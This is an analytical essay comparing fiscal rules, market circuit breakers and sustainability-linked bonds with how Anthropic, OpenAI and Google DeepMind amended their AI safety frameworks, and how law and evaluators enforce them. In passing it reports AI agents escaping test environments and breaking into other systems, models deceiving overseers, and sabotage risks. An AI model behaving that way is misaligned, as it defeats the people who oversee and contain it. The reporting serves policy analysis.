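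In the procedure's first 25 years, the ministers never fined a country for an excessive deficit. Researchers at the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, compared budgets with the EU's fiscal rules from 1998 onwards and found that countries complied a little more than half the time. The economist Wolf Heinrich Reuter found that European countries complied with their own national fiscal rules about half the time. He also found that governments tended to move their budgets towards the limit while a rule was in force, so a rule can do some good even if governments often break it.

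### Switzerland's debt brake

Switzerland's limit on federal spending has held much better. About 85 per cent of voters approved this "debt brake" in 2001, and the government has applied it since the 2003 budget. Each year's ordinary spending may not exceed

G = R × (Y* / Y)

where R is expected revenue, Y is expected national income, and Y* is what national income would be on its long-term trend. Suppose revenue is 70 billion francs and the economy is 2 per cent below trend. The ratio is then about 1.02, and the government may spend 71.4 billion. In a boom it must run a surplus.

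If spending exceeds the ceiling, the excess goes into a running account that later budgets have to balance. In an emergency, a majority of all members in both chambers of parliament can vote to exceed the ceiling, but since 2010 parliament has had to make up that spending too, normally within six years. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to about 97 billion in 2019.

The Swiss parliament has loosened the debt brake in limited ways. It phased in the ceiling when the starting deficit proved larger than expected, and after the Covid-19 pandemic it gave itself until 2035 to pay off the emergency debt. But it can't abolish the brake alone, because the principle is in the constitution, which can be changed only with a majority of both voters and cantons.

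Who can change the rule probably explains much of the difference from the EU procedure. Germany put its own debt brake in its constitution in 2009 but let parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament exempted most defence spending. The new parliament, where the votes would have been harder to find, first met a week later. Politicians also have less reason to get rid of the Swiss rule because it allows deficits in bad years. And it applies to a budget before anyone spends the money.

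The Swiss may have wanted low debt more than people elsewhere did. The debt brake has the support of 85 per cent of voters, which makes it a bit like an if-then plan made by someone with a strong goal. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter pooled studies of fiscal rules in 2018 and found that the apparent effect on deficits was weaker in studies that accounted for thrifty countries being more likely to adopt such rules. Part of the brake's success therefore comes from voters' preferences, which a company can't acquire by copying the rule.

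### Eight amendments

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, or about once every four months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists most of the changes below, and the rest come from comparing the texts.

| Version | Where it became looser | Where it became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate itself led to more testing, and no longer to ASL-3 automatically | A new threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
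| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No general pledge to pause; stronger security became a recommendation | Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
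| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | The AI-research threshold required doubled progress, and not just doubled productivity | – |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | – | The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request outside reviews and had to approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | The threshold for novel weapons required a model to replace a rare specialist | That threshold covered weapons as harmful as Covid-19, where before they had to be far worse |
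| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI's help did not count if overall progress stayed steady; fewer staff had to receive the unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic had to disclose every redaction |

Frequent revision makes a burdensome clause more likely to be dropped, even if each revision is careful. If a clause has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each amendment, its chance of surviving eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. The pledge to pause survived three amendments and was dropped in the fourth.

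Two of the looser provisions were introduced shortly before they would have mattered. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped the general form of that promise 52 days before it activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

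The other change came eight days before activation. The only insiders outside the scope of the ASL-3 security standard had been "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which Anthropic described on its updates page as "a minor revision" to a footnote. Anthropic reasoned that, for biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

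The reasoning is plausible, but it would have been equally plausible in October 2024, when Anthropic rewrote the same standard and specified which attackers it covered. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025, later wrote that some colleagues had understood the standard to cover attacks by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that protecting against these would have been unrealistic in the time available. It looks as if Anthropic reached the deadline with only the narrower protection in place and changed the standard's wording to match.

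### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which narrowed the security standard, opens by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that description in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. But it turns the stronger protections that Anthropic had promised for later thresholds into recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These recommendations include security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights.

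Anthropic also merged two thresholds for AI research. The old policy set the lower one at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one at a model that dramatically accelerated progress. Version 3.0 kept only a threshold close to the upper one, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Removing the lower threshold also removed Anthropic's duty to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic had admitted that crossing the lower threshold was becoming hard to rule out.

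Anthropic also changed the list of risks, adding sabotage by its own models and removing radiological and nuclear weapons. It didn't explain the removal, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In return, Anthropic took on new duties to inform the public. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report covering its released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally, and it must explain why the benefits of continuing justify the risks. It also publicly grades itself against the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Williams and Freund point out that no other leading developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

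Anthropic has met several of the roadmap's goals. By April it had launched its planned research projects on ambitious forms of security and finished an internal report on data retention. Another goal was to find jailbreaks in its weapons filters at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it did so on 6 October, with an automated system that it compared with the results of bounties held between April and September.

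Anthropic's planned responses to the AI-research threshold included the same goal, so when it declared that threshold met on 10 November, it had already done part of what its policy called for. This is good for readiness, and it is also what we should expect when a company chooses its responses partly because they are achievable.

### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky, who led the work and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has elaborated on the third. He said the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without stopping, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly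 as much. The ASL-3 deadline had focused people's efforts because they could imagine meeting it, but for ASL-4 they had to choose between measures that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvement.

Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the higher thresholds, because saying they had could have forced Anthropic to halt. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Still, the same incentive led borrowers to report figures just above their covenant floors, and Karnofsky's admission of it deserves weight because he was advising on the policy.

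A made-up example shows what Anthropic might gain and lose by removing the penalty. Suppose that, out of 100 crossings, a company under the old rule would publicly declare 50 and halt after 10 of them. Under the new rule, it would declare 90 but halt after only four or five. The public would get 40 more warnings, but there would be five or six fewer halts. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone acts on the warnings. Anthropic found that its uncertain evidence had had little effect on governments.

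Williams and Freund set out three options for a company in this position. It could keep the pledge and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much its own models added to the risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

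Williams and Freund pass over a fourth option, making a smaller promise that people could believe. Anthropic could have pledged a delay of fixed length, say six weeks, whenever it declared a threshold met before it had the matching safeguards. In November 2026 it chose to delay pretraining by six weeks without any such pledge, so it could probably have kept one. Williams and Freund do suggest other promises that would have been little burden, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Anthropic had good reason to stop promising the strongest safeguards, because they were impossible, but that doesn't explain why so few smaller promises took their place.

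### The case against it

Many critics objected less to the new text than to what Anthropic had let people believe about the old one. Some reported that employees had told them, repeatedly and explicitly, that the policy bound the company. Others said that people had made career decisions because they believed this. The critics argued that if Anthropic had meant to keep the promise only while its rivals made similar ones, it could have said so in the main text. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

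The critics' other argument comes from Elster. If a company can withdraw a promise whenever its leaders stop thinking it wise, then whether it pauses depends on the leaders' opinion at the time, which they would have held without the promise.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the false impression, but he thinks a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim of these policies. Anthropic's policy had always allowed for revision, and he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also disputes that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, since he began pressing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a promise is bad in itself.

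The record mostly supports his account of the policies' purpose. METR's 2023 proposal and Anthropic's first policy both had an escape clause. He is also right that a firm promise about a fast-changing technology can commit a company to the wrong thing. And changing the policy took a year of effort, which is more than an empty promise would have required.

By Karnofsky's dates, he had been trying for three months to replace the approach when Anthropic published version 2.2 in May 2025, with its "public commitment" in the first sentence. He was only an adviser, and Anthropic had not yet agreed with him. But for most of a year, people outside the company were relying on the promise while the employee working most closely on it thought it was a mistake.

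His request to judge revisions on their merits is least convincing against the critics' strongest argument. People ask for a promise in advance because they don't trust the judgement a company will make later, when it has a product waiting and rivals close behind. If the company may set the promise aside whenever it sincerely judges that best, outsiders still have to rely on that judgement. This is a much bigger problem for a promise to delay, which is always possible to keep, than for a promise of safeguards that nobody could have built in time.

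Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the reports. They add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its beta framework in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium risk levels, keeping only High and Critical. It stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, leaving it to the ordinary usage rules, and gave AI research on improving AI its own category. It also added its exception for careless rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed another change that the company had left out of its summary. OpenAI no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of a model (those trained further for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release the weights.

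These changes did not stop OpenAI from having its filters ready when it first treated a system as High in biology that July.

A company can also change what a rule requires by reinterpreting it, which doesn't leave the dated changelog entry that an amendment would. OpenAI did this in February 2026 when it narrowly interpreted which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed.

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each threshold, which the first version had not done, and described how it would deal with models that deceive their overseers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. But it presented the February security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that adopting them would protect society only if other developers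 did too. Anthropic separated its own plans from its advice to the industry in a similar way a year later. Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with, and few people accused it of breaking its commitments.

### Learning or retreat?

Each of these companies says its amendments reflect what it has learned. Four things help to check that claim: how close the company's models were to the threshold when it made the change, whether the same model would now trigger a weaker response, who had to approve the change, and what the company offered in exchange.

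| Amendment | How close the threshold was | Response to the same model | Offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Eight days before activation | Weaker against insiders | Nothing beyond an explanation |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Two weeks after it admitted trouble ruling out the lower AI-research threshold | Unchanged for ASL-3, much weaker above it | Risk Reports and the roadmap |
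| Anthropic, version 3.2 | No new threshold at issue | Unchanged, with more outside scrutiny | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two months before models neared High in biology | Weaker if a rival is careless, and none for persuasion | A category for AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No threshold declared | Stronger, if others act too | – |

No outside body could veto the change in any of these cases, so they can't be distinguished by who agreed to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust.

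The direction of a rule change seems to be the best sign of whether a company is learning, followed by its timing. A company that is learning should find some of its old rules too lax and others too strict, and should fix both kinds when no pending decision depends on the result. By that standard, version 3.2 was an improvement and the May 2025 change was a small retreat. Version 3.0 repealed the pledge to pause, but it also included some real learning about how to report risks. The year of preparation suggests that Anthropic did not write it to get a particular model released. But less than nine months later, the company declared the surviving AI-research threshold met, which under the old text would have required much stronger security or a pause.

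Anthropic may not have finished changing its policy. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 2 November the company warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold and that it might rewrite the policy. Loosening the response now would fail the timing test outright. OpenAI has been in a similar position since 18 August, when it announced a revision of its framework eleven days after saying that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical.

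The promises of late November are even easier to withdraw. Amodei announced the 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research in an essay, and hoped to formalise such steps over time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), which attacks the wait as hopelessly inadequate, quotes him calling it "an experiment". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. It could also lapse, and unless Anthropic writes it into the policy, that could happen without a board vote or changelog entry. In the same essay, Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He gives no threshold for that belief and names no one other than Anthropic who could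 declare it reached.

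## Triggers that others enforce: automatic mechanisms, law and outside evaluators

In finance, some rules take effect without a decision by the party that would bear the cost. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough, and some companies owe their lenders more interest if they miss an environmental target.

### Circuit breakers in March 2020

The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987. The exchanges responded with market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading after a steep fall to give investors time to think. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

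The 7 per cent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), a computer system checked the index every second and, when the fall reached 7 per cent, sent messages that halted more than 9,000 securities. On 16 March it did so one second after the market opened. Nobody had to judge whether the fall was serious enough, and no trader could ask for an exception.

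At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades contracts based on the same shares, staff still halted trading by hand after hearing of each breach on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during the delays.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Prices became less erratic after trading resumed, although the index later fell further on each of the four days. But the group consisted of exchanges and trading firms reviewing their own rule, and it could not observe what would have happened without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

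A circuit breaker may also cause the price fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, which pushes prices closer to the trigger. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that prices became more volatile and trading increased as the American market approached its limit. But the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back just before the four halts of March 2020. Four halts are too few to settle the question, and the larger body of data supports Chen and colleagues.

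Circuit breakers worked less well in China, which introduced one with a 5 per cent limit in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. According to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, the halts failed to steady the market and made prices take longer to adjust to news.

American exchanges took several attempts to find a suitable limit.

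| Year set | First trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points on the Dow, then 12% | The index rose, so 250 points became a much smaller percentage |
| January 1997 | 350 points, then about 5.4% | It halted trading that October after a fall of only 4.5% |
| April 1998 | 10% | The market fell about 9% within minutes in May 2010, and trading continued |
| 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | It halted trading four times in March 2020 |

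A preset limit therefore has to be updated from time to time. The exchanges changed theirs repeatedly, but each change needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, so no exchange could loosen the rule by itself on the day of a crash.

### Bonds that charge for a missed target

The interest rate on a sustainability-linked bond usually rises if the borrower misses a stated target. The Italian energy company Enel, the largest corporate issuer of these bonds, aimed to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity in 2023. Enel's *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) reports 160 grams, which the accounting firm KPMG verified.

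Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when the Italian government had coal plants run as much as possible to save gas. The company wrote that it would otherwise have beaten the target easily. This may well be true, but the interest rate on ten of its bonds still rose by a quarter of a percentage point.

Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put the total extra interest at about €83 million. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) put the extra interest at €25 million a year, only 0.44 per cent of Enel's interest bill. Enel had also linked some bank loans to the same target, but BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that their rate would rise by just 5 basis points.

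Borrowers also choose targets they expect to meet. From companies' past performance, Feldhütter and colleagues estimated that the average chance of missing a target was between 14 and 39 per cent. InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* describes a review of 111 bonds, a quarter of which let the borrower repay before any penalty began. IFC's *Making Sustainability-Linked Bonds More Impactful* adds that borrowers can set the deadline so late that few interest payments remain. Repaying early and setting a late deadline both resemble amending a safety framework before its threshold is reached.

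Even so, *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) found that companies that issued these bonds later cut their carbon intensity about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that did not. In the paper's model, a company makes the effort only if the penalty is large enough relative to the cost of meeting the target. Enel's penalty was tiny, so probably either the bonds attract companies that already plan to cut emissions, or companies dislike the embarrassment of publicly missing a target more than paying the extra interest.

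An investor quoted by IPE, a magazine for pension funds, worried that companies might give up after missing an unrealistic target. Enel kept its 2030 goal and set a new target of 125 grams for 2026.

### What an AI developer could copy

Circuit breakers strengthen all four links. A computer recognises the condition and starts the response, the exchanges rehearse it, traders who would lose from it have no say, and a regulator must approve any change to the rule. A sustainability-linked bond does less and mainly affects willingness, because the borrower can still miss the target and pay. Both depend on a public number, an outside party that acts on it, and a consequence fixed in advance.

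An AI developer could issue a bond of its own, with a penalty for breaking a promised delay. In the earlier example of a six-week delay while rivals continued, keeping the promise cost the developer about $340 million more than breaking it. Suppose it had $10 billion of such bonds with five years left to run. Ignoring the lower value of later payments, an increase of about 0.7 percentage points would close the gap:

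$10 billion × 0.0068 × 5 = $340 million

That is nearly three times Enel's increase, but a company of Anthropic's size could plausibly pay it. Finding a number to base the payment on is harder. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so lenders and borrower would keep arguing about whether a payment was due.

It is much easier to establish that a training run has ended or that a report is late than that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is the closest any developer has come to adopting an automatic pause. The wait is close to automatic because it starts with an easily established event and doesn't require anyone to find the model dangerous, but no outsider enforces it.

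### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers their thresholds and safeguards. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which should make a developer somewhat more willing to keep it.

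But the developer still writes the framework and can amend it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also choose which document the law applies to. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Anthropic could therefore break a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily breaking this part of the law.

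The penalty is also small. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps it at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. At the $50 million weekly profit assumed in the earlier example, a company would earn $1 million in about three and a half hours. A court finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt its reputation far more than the fine would.

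SB 53 doesn't provide for regular inspections, so the Attorney General depends on what developers and their employees report. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, so they may help only the state recognise a danger.

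Public evidence of enforcement is thin. The state has not even confirmed that it is investigating the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

The law's computing threshold could also go out of date, as the 350-point limit did in 1997. If training efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, after two years a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations with about a ninth as many, and the law would not cover the new model. For now this matters little for the leading companies, whose largest models are far above the threshold.

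### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there has been nothing to enforce yet. Legislators rewrote it to follow California's law closely, including the requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also register with the state, and a new permanent office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. California has no permanent body whose job includes checking on developers.

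Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on checking. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could notice that a company had skipped a test or left a safeguard unfinished. That would strengthen recognition and readiness, but an annual audit could easily come months after a model's release.

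The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. A code of practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Its safety chapter requires signatories to adopt and implement a framework, and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company still sets its own standard for acceptable risk, but the European Commission can question its judgement.

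Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). In the example of the six-week delay, the developer would keep its promise while its rivals continued only if the fine for breaking it was at least $680 million. A fine of 3 per cent reaches that amount when annual turnover is about $23 billion. The European law could therefore change the decision of a developer that large if it expected to pay the maximum, but the American fines could not.

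The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. In early December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can enforce promises about released models but may have little power over promises about training and internal use, where the costliest delays would occur.

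### Boards, trusts and employees

In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Anthropic must also get the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and brief the trust regularly. These powers make it harder for executives to overlook evidence or pick a friendly reviewer, so they mainly help ensure that the company recognizes when a commitment's conditions have been met. The trust cannot order a halt. It has a say in choosing directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that process would probably be too slow to stop an imminent release.

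OpenAI's equivalent has a stronger formal power. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent could require safeguards, including halting a model's release. This directly addresses willingness, because the executives who want to launch a product don't make the final decision. But the committee's members are OpenAI directors, and in Biyalogorsky's experiments people who shared the original optimism about a product also persisted with it.

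Employees may be the first to know that a company has skipped a safeguard. In February 2026 Anthropic gave its staff a revised policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the revised reporting policy in March. The revision added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Staff can also report anonymously. Each year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments.

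California's SB 53 protects some AI company employees from retaliation for reporting safety concerns. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, who may report a substantial danger to public safety or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or federal regulators. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that an employee who reports a concern through the company's internal channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. But legislators removed contractors from the protections, and a salesperson or an engineer without safety responsibilities who discovers a problem may not qualify either.

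These channels make it more likely that someone will discover a broken promise or a quiet change in how the company interprets one. They can't help when the company openly amends the rule, because then there is no violation to report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work much more closely with them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

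Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access to information, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop a practice, and none of these evaluators can halt a training run or a release. A medical trial's monitoring board cannot order a halt either, but the trial's sponsor agrees beforehand on the stopping boundary that the board applies. No AI developer has agreed to treat an evaluator's finding as a declaration that its model has crossed a threshold.

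Redaction can remove the most important fact, as it did with the acceleration figure in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Even when evaluators must withhold their reasons to protect confidential details, a developer could always let them publish a one-word answer to whether they think the developer has crossed a threshold.

Embedded evaluators improve recognition that a commitment's condition has been met more than any other measure available to AI developers, because they see evidence while there is still time to act on it. They also make a broken promise more likely to be discovered, though in the example of the six-week delay, better detection alone did not make the developer willing to wait. Both companies granted this access voluntarily, so they could narrow it if an evaluator became inconvenient.

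### Statements to investors

A company that sells shares to the American public faces much larger penalties for false statements about safety than for its safety practices. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses caused by an important false statement or omission in the registration statement, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

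Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering. If those shares later lost 10 per cent of their value because the company had omitted something about safety, buyers could claim about $8 billion, roughly 8,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Many law firms earn their income from such cases, so enforcement doesn't depend on one state official. Investors, like Enel's bondholders, also stand to gain money by checking.

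This liability strengthens recognition and probably helped prompt Anthropic's November 2026 declaration, but it does little for the other links. A company can satisfy securities law by warning investors that it may abandon a promise, as Anthropic did when it wrote that it might change its policy. The pressure also weakens after the offering, because people who sue over later statements generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. And the law protects shareholders, who might prefer that a company break a costly promise as long as it tells them.

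### Misfires, concealment and candour

The history of circuit breakers supports the common complaint that rigid triggers misfire. A limit on a benchmark score could be as crude as the Chinese limit of 5 per cent, and developers might rush to finish training before they reached it, as traders rush to sell. But an American circuit breaker does little damage when it misfires, because the first halt lasts only 15 minutes. A shorter pause can be justified by weaker evidence, so a developer could likewise accept an automatic pause of a week or two and leave longer halts to people who have studied the evidence.

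A penalty can also give a company a reason to hide bad results, as loan covenants did for borrowers and the pledge to pause did for Anthropic. The remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than the original failure. Suppose a company that admits a breach pays a fine F, while one that hides it pays F plus a further fine G if someone finds out, which happens with probability q. Admitting the breach is cheaper when

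F < q(F + G), or G > F(1 − q)/q

If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the fine for concealment must be more than nine times the fine for the breach to make disclosure cheaper than hiding. California's SB 53 caps both fines at $1 million, so a company that thinks only about fines would hide a breach whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. The law does avoid one version of this problem, because it punishes a developer for breaking its framework or making false statements, but not for announcing that a model has crossed a threshold.

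Legal duties may make companies less frank. If any ambitious promise could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will advise executives to promise less and in vaguer terms. Anthropic's decision to write a separate framework for legal purposes is consistent with this concern, though it also left the company freer to experiment in its voluntary policy. California's legislators responded to the concern by exempting statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

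In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and investigators learn about mistakes they would otherwise miss. Safety regulators could offer AI developers similar leniency for promptly reporting missed tests or faulty safeguards. This leniency would suit honest mistakes better than a deliberate decision to ignore a threshold.

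Liability doesn't always make developers less candid. Anthropic did not disclose in its system card that it had met the AI-research threshold, but it did so a day later in a filing that exposed it to lawsuits.

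## Estimating whether a current commitment will take effect

As of December 2026, AI developers promise many safeguards but few halts. The table lists the main commitments at five companies. Most of Anthropic's are in the policy it adopted in July, but the 14-day wait appears only in Amodei's November essay. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the frameworks those companies published in 2025, and later revisions may have changed the details.

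| Developer | Condition | Promised response | Is a halt promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | No |
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles its pace because of AI, or models could replace the research staff | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, published reports | Only in two situations that depend on rivals |
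| Anthropic | It finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Wait 14 days before using the model to improve later ones | No |
| OpenAI | A model reaches High | Add adequate safeguards before release | Release only |
| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical | Add safeguards during development as well | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | Review the case for the model's safety before release | Release only |
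| Meta | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Restrict access to a few experts and stop development | Yes, until Meta can reduce the risk |
| xAI | A model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted questions about biological or chemical weapons | Improve the safeguards before release | Release only |

In every row, the company itself decides whether the condition is met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, senior leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

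Several of these promises also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, and Google DeepMind presents its security levels as advice for the whole industry. Meta's condition may not be met if another company's model already offers the same dangerous help, because Meta's model would then not "uniquely" enable the harm.

Anthropic added a sentence to its policy in April 2026 to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't give anyone else a reason to expect that it will pause.

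OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest at any company that has declared a model to be at its top level, but it may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The promise is also missing from the main provisions of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy the law. That document describes its top level of hacking ability in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but if the remaining risk is too high, its stated response is to withhold the model from deployment until the safeguards improve. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under California's SB 53, so the state may be unable to fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only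 in the other framework.

### How twelve frameworks scored

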